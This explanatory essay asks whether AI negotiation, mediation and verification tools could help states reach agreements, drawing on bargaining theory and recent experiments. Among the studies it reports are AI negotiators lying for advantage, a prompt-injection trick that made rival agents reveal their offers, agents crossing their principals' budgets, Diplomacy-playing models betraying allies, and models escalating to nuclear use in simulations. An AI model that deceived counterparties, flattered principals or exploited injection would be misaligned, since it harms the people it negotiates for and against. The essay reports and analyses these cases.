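# Can AI Negotiation and Coordination Tools Help States Reach Agreements They Otherwise Could Not?

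## Why do states fail to reach agreements that would benefit both?

States bargain over borders, weapons, trade and pollution, and often fail to agree even when a deal would have left all of them better off. War is the most destructive of these failures and the one political scientists have studied most closely, so the theory is largely about war. Since about 2020, some AI researchers have asked whether software could help, for example by searching for deals, carrying confidential information between rivals, or checking that each side keeps its word.

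Opinions differ on how much AI tools could help. The hopeful case comes mainly from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that negotiators often miss the best deals because they lack time or a safe way to share information, and that AI could help with both problems. Sceptics reply that rivals mostly distrust each other's statements and promises, and that faster software doesn't remove their reasons for distrust. Some people who work on such tools share the doubt. In July 2026 researchers, developers and democracy practitioners met in Seoul to discuss AI for democratic decision-making, and 57 of them voted on 33 statements. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* report on the meeting, they agreed most widely that most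 current AI cooperation tools will fail once they meet real political incentives. The participants were thinking more about citizens' assemblies and legislatures than about diplomacy, but diplomats have at least as much reason to bluff.

### The bargaining range

Most work on this question starts from a puzzle in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war wastes lives and money, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the fighting ends in. Saying that a state expected to gain, or that no world government was there to stop it, therefore does little to explain why it went to war. An adequate explanation must identify what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred.

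Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, which they will divide once, this year. A war would cost each side 10, and both know that A would win it 70% of the time. Fighting is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to B. A does better than war with any share above 60, and B with any share above 20, so any split that gives A between 60 and 80 is better than war for both.

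That set of deals is the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two war costs. If A grew stronger, the range would move up but not disappear, so an unequal balance of power does not by itself prevent a deal. Fearon scales the prize to 1 and writes *p* for A's chance of winning and *c* for each side's costs, so the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country and that they can divide the prize. The second assumption looks doubtful for a throne or a holy city. Fearon thinks indivisibility rarely prevents a deal, because states can add money or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where domestic opinion rules out such trades, the two sides could still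 in principle draw lots. But the loser would have to accept the outcome, so Powell (2006) argues that supposedly indivisible prizes are really a problem of commitment.

### Private information

In a second version of the example, A knows its own strength but B does not. A is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 40% chance. B thinks the two equally likely and makes one final offer, which A can accept or reject by going to war. A strong A still refuses anything under 60. A weak A would get 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 on average by fighting, so it accepts any offer of at least 30.

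B has two offers worth considering. If it offers 60, either kind of A accepts and B keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 30, there is a 50% chance that A is weak and accepts, leaving B with 70, and a 50% chance that A is strong and fights, leaving B with 20. The lower offer gives B an average of 45, so B risks it, and war follows half the time.

War can happen here without either state making a mistake. B knows that offering 60 would keep the peace, and that peace on those terms is better than fighting, but trying for more gives it a better result on average. If B thought A was more than 60% likely to be strong, or if war cost each side more than 15, B would offer 60. Fearon proves more generally that the side making the demand runs some risk of war whenever its own costs of fighting are low enough.

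B cannot find out whether A is strong just by asking. Suppose B promised 60 to an A that called itself strong and 30 to an A that called itself weak. A weak A would gain 30 by lying, so both kinds would give the same answer and B would learn nothing. This also hurts a strong A, because B cannot tell its true claim from a weak A's bluff. A claim of strength is credible only if A backs it with an action that a weak state would be unwilling to take. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, and issuing public threats that a leader could not drop without political damage at home. Several of these actions are dangerous. Mobilisation, for example, is convincing partly because it creates a risk of war.

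A state's warnings may fail to persuade a rival that expects it to bluff. In July 1914 the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. A state may also be unable to prove its strength without giving up a military advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence about both armies, put the odds at even. Japan wanted a compromise and might have got one had Russia known what Japan knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan could not prove them without revealing how it planned to fight, which would have spoiled the plan.

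If B could reliably check A's strength, it would offer 60 to a strong A and 30 to a weak one. This would prevent war and raise B's average payoff from 45 to 55. A gains nothing in this version, so it would want something in return for allowing the check. This potential to prevent war explains the interest in structured transparency, which means arrangements that let a party learn one agreed fact from secret data and nothing else.

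Fearon points out a weakness in his own account of private information. If secrets about military strength drove many crises, leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's *willingness* to fight. Disagreements about who would win may therefore come more from the difficulty of predicting the outcome than from secrets. Better AI forecasting could narrow a disagreement between two general staffs who read the same evidence differently, and Forethought suggests that trusted forecasting systems could bring the parties' expectations closer together. Forecasting could help much less when one side is hiding evidence.

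Gartzke (1999) raises a different objection in *War Is in the Error Term*, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not enough to explain why it occurs in one case and not another. The example supports this, since B offers 30 both in the crisis that ends peacefully and in the one that ends in war. If Gartzke is right, the benefit of a tool that reduced uncertainty would be visible only as a lower frequency of war across many disputes, and any single success would be weak evidence that the tool worked.

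### Commitment

Even when neither side has any secrets, a deal that both want can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it, and both know this. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. A truce would suit them both, but neither can believe the other's promise to keep it.

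Often a state becomes tempted to break an agreement only after making it, because a shift in power or the concession itself lets it demand better terms. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks both governments would have preferred to avoid the Winter War that followed. More talking would not have helped, because the Finns were worried about what Stalin would do once he had the islands, and nothing he said beforehand could bind him.

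*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds both private information and commitment problems in the rivalry over AI itself. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are but not what algorithms run in them, so much information stays private. The essay treats commitment as the more serious problem. Its author thinks it more likely than not that a country which alone developed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would gain a decisive advantage over every other country. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking its earlier treaties, so its rivals have little reason to rely on those treaties now. The estimate is one person's judgement, but the argument requires only that rival governments take the possibility seriously.

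### Search

In Fearon's model, states see every possible deal and weigh them all instantly. Real delegations get tired and run out of time, and they may also face dozens of other parties, each with its own red lines. Even two states negotiating over 20 issues, with only two possible outcomes on each, have more than a million packages to choose from. So linking issues, which makes a prize divisible in theory, also makes good divisions hard to find. Slow communication can make matters worse. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow installed their hotline afterwards.

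Search is the most straightforward of the three obstacles, and the one where what a computer would contribute is easiest to see. But it matters least in the disputes that theorists of war worry about most. In the example, A and B fight even though they have only a single number to agree on.

### Which tool for which obstacle

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed three kinds of coordination tool in 2025: automated negotiation, automated verification or enforcement of treaties, and structured transparency. Forethought's 2026 follow-up, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes six designs in more detail. The tools correspond to the obstacles roughly as follows.

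| Proposed tool | What it would do | Obstacle | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview 3 to 300 people privately, map their disagreements, redraft proposals until most can accept one | Search | Users who lie to the system or manipulate it |
| Automated negotiation | Let an AI delegate bargain for each party through a neutral AI mediator | Search; private information in part | Security; delegates that please their principals without serving them |
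| Background networking | Find people whose wants and offers match | Search | Privacy and surveillance |
| AI arbitration | Rule quickly and cheaply on disputes over a contract | Commitment, where someone enforces the ruling | Proof of neutrality; legal recognition |
| Structured transparency for democratic oversight | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Private information, between citizens and their own institutions | Institutions that doctor the records |
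| Confidential monitoring and verification | Let an AI auditor read one party's data, answer agreed questions about it, then delete it | Private information; commitment, where the fear is of hidden cheating | Very high reliability |
| Treaty enforcement | Give AI systems the power to carry out certain provisions | Commitment | Robustness; the danger of locking in a bad choice |

Some of the six designs that Forethought sketched in 2026 have little to offer rival states. Governments rarely need help finding their rivals, and arbitration works between firms because a court or an escrow account can enforce the ruling, which rival states usually lack. The designs most relevant to high-stakes diplomacy are those for negotiation, verification and enforcement. Forethought ranks confidential monitoring as the hardest of the six to achieve with present technology, says that the security needed for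 high-stakes negotiation does not yet exist, and expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses will. It considers facilitation fairly feasible already, but facilitation addresses the problem of finding a deal.

Automated negotiation tries to address two obstacles at once. An AI delegate negotiates on behalf of one party. An AI mediator serves all parties, hearing each in confidence and proposing terms without revealing what it has heard. Confidentiality helps when a party fears leaks, but it does not remove a weak A's incentive to lie. If admitting weakness to the mediator brings A a share of 30 and claiming strength brings 60, A will claim strength, however well the mediator keeps secrets. Forethought acknowledges that, because of impossibility theorems, lying to the mediator will sometimes benefit a party unless the designers give up many good deals. It hopes for designs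 in which lying seldom helps much, or in which a party cannot easily tell when it would.

Both Forethought pieces warn that small groups could use the same tools to gain power over everyone else, and the later one mentions price-fixing and coup plots. Commitment devices add another risk, since states could use them to make binding threats as well as binding promises. Forethought still favours building some of these tools, partly because it expects others to build them anyway, with less care.

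### The Cooperative AI framework

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) covers much of this ground in an earlier and broader framework. It proposed a research field devoted to helping people, machines and organisations improve their joint welfare, and divided the abilities that cooperation requires into four: understanding other parties, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions that support the rest. The paper draws directly on Fearon. Understanding and communication address failures of information, while commitment addresses cases such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where better information doesn't help because each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other side cooperates would solve the dilemma, but such conditional promises are usually much harder to construct than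 unconditional ones.

Dafoe and colleagues also see a role for AI in designing rules that give parties an incentive to report honestly. Forethought's mediator would need such rules. They acknowledge several impossibility results in this area but describe "islands of possibility" among them. In discussing institutions, they cite Fearon's conjecture that changing the rules of the game is the harder and more important part of cooperation. They mention disarmament and avoiding nuclear war as examples of what is at stake, but they did not expect the field to begin with those problems.

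The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, has continued to develop the framework, with a growing emphasis on dangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Foundation's first technical report, shifts the focus from opportunities to how groups of AI agents can go wrong. It identifies three kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors. Two of these factors, information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust, are Fearon's two mechanisms applied to AI agents instead of states. In June 2026 the Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited work on the safety of large populations of interacting agents, including tests of the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment.

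Funding for tools that help human negotiators remains separate and narrower. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* invites proposals for tools that improve negotiation, bargaining and conflict resolution, and lists armed conflict and climate change among the problems important enough to qualify. Applicants must show that their system deals directly with the parties' conflicting interests. Text summarisers and most chatbots are not eligible, though the Foundation says it receives many such applications.

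## Can AI find deals that human negotiators miss?

Suppose states A and B are negotiating over a fishing ground and a railway. A values the fishing ground at 8 and the railway at 2, and B values them the other way round. If they split each one evenly, both get 5. If A takes the fishing ground and B takes the railway, both get 8. Negotiators call this exchange logrolling. It is easy to miss because each side tends to hide which issue it cares about most, for fear that the other will demand more in return for it. An AI system could help by working through far more possible packages than a delegation can, or by collecting information from each side that it would not tell the other.

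### Delegates and a mediator

Forethought's design for automated negotiation combines both kinds of help. Each party begins by briefing an AI delegate. The delegate reads the background documents, asks its principal (the person or government it represents) about anything unclear, and builds a model of what the principal wants. It then works out a bargaining strategy. If an important issue comes up and the delegate cannot confidently predict the principal's view, it asks.

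The parties' delegates give confidential information to a neutral AI mediator, which searches for packages that all the parties would like. The mediator sends these proposals to the delegates, and each delegate passes them on to the party it represents, with an analysis of the trade-offs and of how hard it would be to get more. In an ordinary dispute, a trusted third party could run the mediator. When the stakes are higher, Forethought suggests cryptographic security and code that is open to inspection.

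Forethought recommends starting with small disputes, such as where to set an office thermostat. Even there, an AI delegate might learn to please the person it represents instead of serving that person's interests. Such a delegate could tell a foreign minister that the ministry's opening position is excellent when the other side will never accept it. The parties may also have reasons to mislead the mediator, and a better search for deals would not remove those reasons.

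### Experiments with AI negotiators

Researchers have tested parts of this design, mostly on business problems. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked 23 pairs of students from an MBA negotiation course to agree on the terms of a job offer, then gave the same exercise to pairs of identical language models. Each side had a scoring sheet, so the researchers could calculate the largest possible joint gain over having no deal. The students achieved 87.4% of that gain on average. Pairs of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, achieved 96.0%, compared with 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then added software that made the models track the other side's preferences and plan each round. With this help, no model did significantly worse than the students.

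GPT-5 also negotiated directly against students. When they haggled over the price of a property, where one side's gain is the other's loss, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain. In a job negotiation with several issues, students who had just been coached on trading one issue against another took 53.8%, not a statistically significant lead. So the model's clearest advantage over people was in dividing a fixed sum. That skill doesn't create new deals, and a state that expected to lose from it would have a reason to keep AI out of the talks.

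Models that lied more than their opponents also tended to get a larger share. Another language model counted the lies, and the researchers checked its counts against human judgements. Many models lied more when price was the only issue, since the other side could not check claims about costs or rival offers. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in negotiations over several issues and 46.8% in negotiations over price alone.

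*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, found no overall advantage for AI in its bargaining games. In the games, 216 people and several leading language models achieved similar total gains within their own groups, though the models traded more cautiously. GPT-5's improvement over students is therefore real but depends on the model, the task and the scoring sheet. A foreign ministry has no agreed number for how much it loses by making a concession, and its departments may still be arguing about that when the talks begin.

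The largest experiment, on negotiating style, was a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT held in February 2025. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents bargained over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). They carried out more than 180,000 negotiations, and the researchers published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2026.

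Agents told to be warm and empathetic generally did better than cold or ruthless ones, mainly because they reached more deals. Dominant agents could get better terms when there was a deal, but the aggressive ones were also more likely to end up without one. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0" did well by combining warmth with dominance. It built rapport, then used what it had learned to push for good terms.

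It is hard to know how far this carries over to diplomacy. The same small model was on both sides of every negotiation, so part of the effect may come from how OpenAI trained that model to respond to politeness. Power is also very unequal in many negotiations between states, and Curhan thinks warmth may matter less when it is, because a side with poor alternatives will stay at the table even if treated badly.

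One successful agent, "Inject+Voss", used a trick that would be more worrying in diplomacy. It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, with an assurance that it would not see the answers. Many language models will follow such an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. A human diplomat would probably recognise the request as absurd. The attack needed only a chat message, and an AI delegate given a government's red lines would be a natural target for the other side's intelligence service.

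Bargaining between unequal agents carries other risks. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. When a strong model bought from weaker ones, the sellers earned 9.5% less on average than in a match between equals, and 14% less in the worst case. Weak buyers paid about 2% more. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and then paid more than the list price.

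Every model in the study sometimes agreed to exceed its buyer's budget, from 0.36% of cases for the most careful model to 11.76% for the least careful. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an agent with $500 to spend agreed to buy an iPhone for $900. The diplomatic equivalent of a budget is a red line, and even the lowest rate would mean crossing one about once in 300 negotiations. Requiring human approval for every deal would let states reject bad ones, but it would not undo the disclosure of anything the agent had already revealed.

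Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. In the *PieArena* tests, GPT-4.1 got its calculations right only 5.4% of the time, while the later GPT-5.2 got them right every time. But this progress does not ensure that both sides have equally good agents. A poor state might face a rival with a better model and more computing power to run it, and would have good reason to insist on a shared mediator or human negotiators.

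There is less evidence on how people and AI systems negotiate together. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each game. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate played on the player's behalf. People preferred the adviser but gained most when they had access to the delegate. Even players who chose not to use a delegate benefited, because they received better offers from those who did.

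AI mediators have been tested mostly in simulations. In *ProMediate* (2025), a mediator with some social intelligence increased consensus among competitive parties by 3.6% more than a generic mediator did. The gains were larger and more consistent when the parties were accommodating, which suggests that such a mediator is less reliable in disputes where the parties need more help.

### Diplomacy, the board game

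The board game Diplomacy resembles relations between states more closely than negotiating a job offer does. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. In the 2022 study *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, agents that could agree on joint plans won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that chose moves in the same way but could not communicate. Agents could also profit by breaking their agreements, but they gained much less when the others punished them for it.

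Those agents exchanged formal proposals, whereas Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, negotiated in ordinary English. A planning algorithm predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 online games against 82 people, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

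Meta tried to make Cicero honest, but Park and colleagues argued in *AI Deception* (2024) that it failed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England it would help defend those waters. But after two dozen more games against people, Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) that Cicero won mainly through strategy and was still limited at both deception and persuasion. Its victories are therefore weak evidence that AI can persuade a rival to make a deal.

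General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In 2025, Alex Duffy described in *Every* a series of games between leading models, played on software he had built with colleagues. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its allies. It helped to draw Claude Opus 4 into a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then betrayed Opus. The game rewards deception more than real diplomacy does, because players need not deal with each other after it ends. Still, the same model could presumably be just as deceptive when negotiating for a government if its instructions were simply to win.

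### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers have tested on thousands of people. The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. One language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose a winner. The members then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses them to revise it.

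In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members also tended to agree more after the process. The human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the comparison does not show that the system would beat a professional mediator.

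The main objection to using this for diplomacy is that participants gave up nothing by endorsing a group statement on an issue such as the minimum wage, while a government that endorses a border may give up land. The participants also had little reason to misstate their views, whereas a government could write an extreme opinion to pull the draft towards its side. The second model would treat that opinion as sincere, because it predicts approval from what people have written.

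The procedure seems better suited to the parts of diplomacy where the wording is in dispute. Delegations to a climate summit can spend days on a paragraph that contains few commitments, and a system that drafts quickly and predicts objections could save them time. It might also help a government find a position that all its ministries can support before it meets other governments.

### What diplomats do with AI now

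The publicly known uses of AI in peace negotiations are more modest than Forethought's design. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has built a model to look for terms on which Russia and Ukraine might stop fighting. NPR reported in 2025 that the lab was training it on hundreds of peace treaties and dozens of news articles about each side's position. Such a model can find clauses that worked in earlier settlements and points where the two public positions overlap. But governments choose their public positions partly to influence their opponents, so it is seldom clear from news articles which demands are bluffs.

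Harvard's Belfer Center has started a project, MOVE 37, to design and prototype AI tools for diplomacy and negotiation. According to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*, participants in its launch discussion worried that AI systems would favour individualistic assumptions unless developers included more of the world's languages and cultures. This matters especially in mediation, because a delegation is unlikely to confide in software it suspects of reflecting its opponent's assumptions.

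At least one negotiator has described using AI for his own side. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of President Putin, said AI helps make a draft agreement reflect Russia's position. This use is probably common, since it requires neither the other side's cooperation nor a mediator that both sides trust.

Using AI this way to help one side does little to make more agreements possible. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, a more skilful draft might move A's share from 68 to 72, but it would not widen the bargaining range of 60 to 80. It could even make failure more likely if each side's software pushes for its own end of that range. *LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of four language models with human negotiators, found that the models tended to start from extreme positions and adapted less than people did to the balance of power between the parties.

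A government's own AI might find a concession that matters little to its side but a great deal to the other, and propose a trade that its officials had missed. The better offers that delegates produced in *Choose Your Agent* are some evidence for this. One-sided tools could also help small states, whose delegations often lack the staff to analyse every clause. Either benefit will depend largely on what officials ask for, since asking a tool to make a draft reflect the national position is unlikely to produce a list of useful concessions.

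### Crisis simulations

Governments might also consult AI when talks are failing and a war looks possible. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested how five language models behave in a crisis. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country, and over 14 turns they could choose actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now long out of date.

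In 2025 Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave significantly less escalatory advice than Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. The models also tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A ministry's choice of model could therefore affect the advice it gets without its officials noticing.

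Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. They reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to make concessions or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

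The last result shows how sensitive these simulations are to their design. The same model may escalate more or less if a researcher changes the deadline or the way players are scored. The models may also treat the exercise as fiction, since much of the writing about nuclear crises in their training data is fiction, and stories in which everyone backs down are rare. Real leaders would also hear from generals and diplomats, and would have to live with the consequences of their decisions. For these reasons, the 95% is not an estimate of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war.

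The simulations give reason to doubt that a model that negotiates well over a job offer will also be good at backing down. They are much weaker evidence about mediators, because Payne's models played rivals trying to win, and none was asked to find terms that both sides could accept.

### Missing evaluations

A useful test of AI for diplomacy would have to measure more than whether the parties sign an agreement. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries negotiating over tariffs and trade shares. The software checks that each agreement is feasible, carries it out as far as the exporters' capacity allows, and scores the effect on each country's economy. A language model that reasoned step by step reached agreement 75% of the time but scored 57.1 out of 100 on economic results. An agent that learned from the results of its earlier agreements scored 68.8. Some agreements failed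 because an exporter had promised more than it could produce. Giving one partner a larger share of a market also left less for the others.

TradeWar's economies are artificial, and its countries do not go to war, but even this much realism is unusual. Pozniak and Sania pointed out in July 2026 that AI for foreign policy has had little evaluation. This will be hard to fix, because a realistic test of a negotiating tool would need records of what governments were privately willing to accept, and governments usually keep those secret for decades.

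## Can AI let rivals check each other without exposing their secrets?

Rivals can lie to an AI mediator even if it keeps their secrets, and a more capable model would not fully solve this. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a simple negotiation in which a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them, and neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever both would benefit, unless someone forces the two to take part or an outsider subsidises the deal.

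Suppose a government would sell a patrol boat for anything above 40, and its neighbour would pay up to 70. A mediator that splits the difference would set a price of 55. But if the seller claims to need 60, the price rises to 65. The buyer has a similar reason to understate its limit, and if both lie by enough, a sale that would have benefited both falls through. The mediator could remove the incentive to lie by paying the seller the buyer's figure, 70, and charging the buyer the seller's figure, 40. Neither could then improve its price by lying, but the mediator would lose 30 on the sale.

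The damage is often modest. If each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best unsubsidised procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the boat at least 25 more than the seller does. That still captures 84% of the possible gains. So although Forethought concedes that parties will sometimes gain by misleading its mediator, this need not ruin the design for ordinary trades. The risk is greater between armed rivals, where a missed deal may mean a war.

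### Mediators without enforcement power

Mediators between states usually cannot impose a settlement either. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that this matters less than one might expect. In its model, two states dispute a prize, and each privately knows whether it is strong or weak. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of it, a strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, and each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state expects 64 from fighting a weak rival and 40 from fighting a strong one. That averages 52, so it would reject an even split of 50 each, and no division can give both states 52.

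The best mediator for this dispute privately asks each state whether it is strong or weak. If both say they are weak, it proposes an even split. If only one claims to be strong, it proposes 64–36 about 69% of the time and an even split otherwise. If both claim to be strong, it proposes an even split 43% of the time and otherwise quits, which means war. A strong state offered 50 cannot tell whether its rival is weak, and fighting is also worth exactly 50 to it on average, so it has no reason to refuse. A weak state gains nothing by claiming strength, because it might end up fighting a strong rival. One dispute in seven still ends in war, but an arbitrator with the power to impose terms could do no better.

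The result depends on confidentiality and on the mediator's willingness to quit. A human mediator who could still prevent a war will find it hard to walk away, and Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may be no better than direct talks without a commitment to quit. Software might have an advantage because both states could inspect the rule that makes it quit, but they could still hire another mediator the next day. The kind of secret also matters. Fey and Ramsay found no benefit from private shuttle diplomacy in a model where states hide how costly war would be for them, rather than how likely they are to win.

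How states settle disputes can also affect how many disputes arise. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2016) add a stage before the dispute in which each state secretly decides whether to arm. Direct talks reveal something about each side's strength, so rivals are more willing to give way to a state that has armed. This makes arming more rewarding and less likely to end in war, so more states arm. In some versions of the model, the total risk of war is higher than it would be without talks.

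Confidential mediation avoids this harm. To keep weak states honest, the mediator has to offer terms under which they gain nothing by pretending to be strong, and those terms also reduce the gain from becoming strong. If the model is right, an AI tool that only made direct talks more informative could encourage arming, while a confidential mediator would not. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections or espionage would increase or reduce arming.

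### Prediction and concealment

A government might use AI to estimate a rival's strength from satellite images, purchases and intercepted messages, instead of relying on the rival's honesty. There is some evidence that such knowledge helps. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found in *Spying from Space* (2021) that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in disputes with many deaths.

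But a state that expects its rival to make such predictions can try harder to hide. In a 2008 model, Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed that states may deliberately create uncertainty about their own strength by arming unpredictably and keeping programmes secret. Better prediction could therefore lead states to use more decoys and secret budgets, without leaving anyone much better informed. Better prediction would probably help most when a great power faces a small state that cannot afford much concealment. Between two great powers, concealment might keep pace with prediction. A state is more likely to help its rival learn the truth if it has agreed to the check and can limit what the check reveals.

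### Inspection and military secrets

States have rarely agreed to such checks on their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors can learn more than whether a state is cheating. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how best to attack it. Without this risk, a state could dispel fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, so those fears alone do not explain why states rarely agree.

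Inspections must therefore catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Suppose deterrence requires a 70% chance of catching a violation, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance of catching one would also expose the host's air defences. Then no level of inspection works, and the arms race continues. If inspections exposed the air defences only above a 90% chance of detection, any level between 70% and 90% would work.

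Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them as a check on Germany. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only when they thought these posed little risk to other secrets.

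Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides in their model would always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would lose nothing by trying, because it would detect a violation in time to respond as it would have without a deal. This result is the best argument for structured transparency. A tool that confirmed the absence of banned missiles and revealed nothing about air defences would raise the 50% ceiling in the example, perhaps far enough to make an agreement possible.

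Real governments may have other reasons to refuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to verify it, and that today's rivals do not seem to be. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary, she argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

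### How an AI auditor would work

Suppose two states agree that neither will build more than 100 long-range missiles a year. In Forethought's design, they would first choose an AI auditor together and write down the questions it may answer, such as whether a particular factory exceeded the limit. The host state then gives the auditor its production records, purchase orders and other data. The auditor looks for gaps and asks for whatever seems missing. If the factory bought 140 guidance units, the auditor might ask what happened to the other 40.

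The AI auditor's report answers the agreed questions and describes how complete the auditor's access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to distort its conclusions. After both states receive the report, the operator deletes the host's data from the auditor's servers, whereas a human inspector cannot forget the layout of the factory. A more ambitious version would use hardware that can prove which software it is running and that it has no way to keep or transmit the data.

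Even short answers can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. Seven yes-or-no questions can identify any whole number from 1 to 100, so a rival could discover how many missiles the factory made without seeing a record. The treaty would have to limit the questions as strictly as it protects the data.

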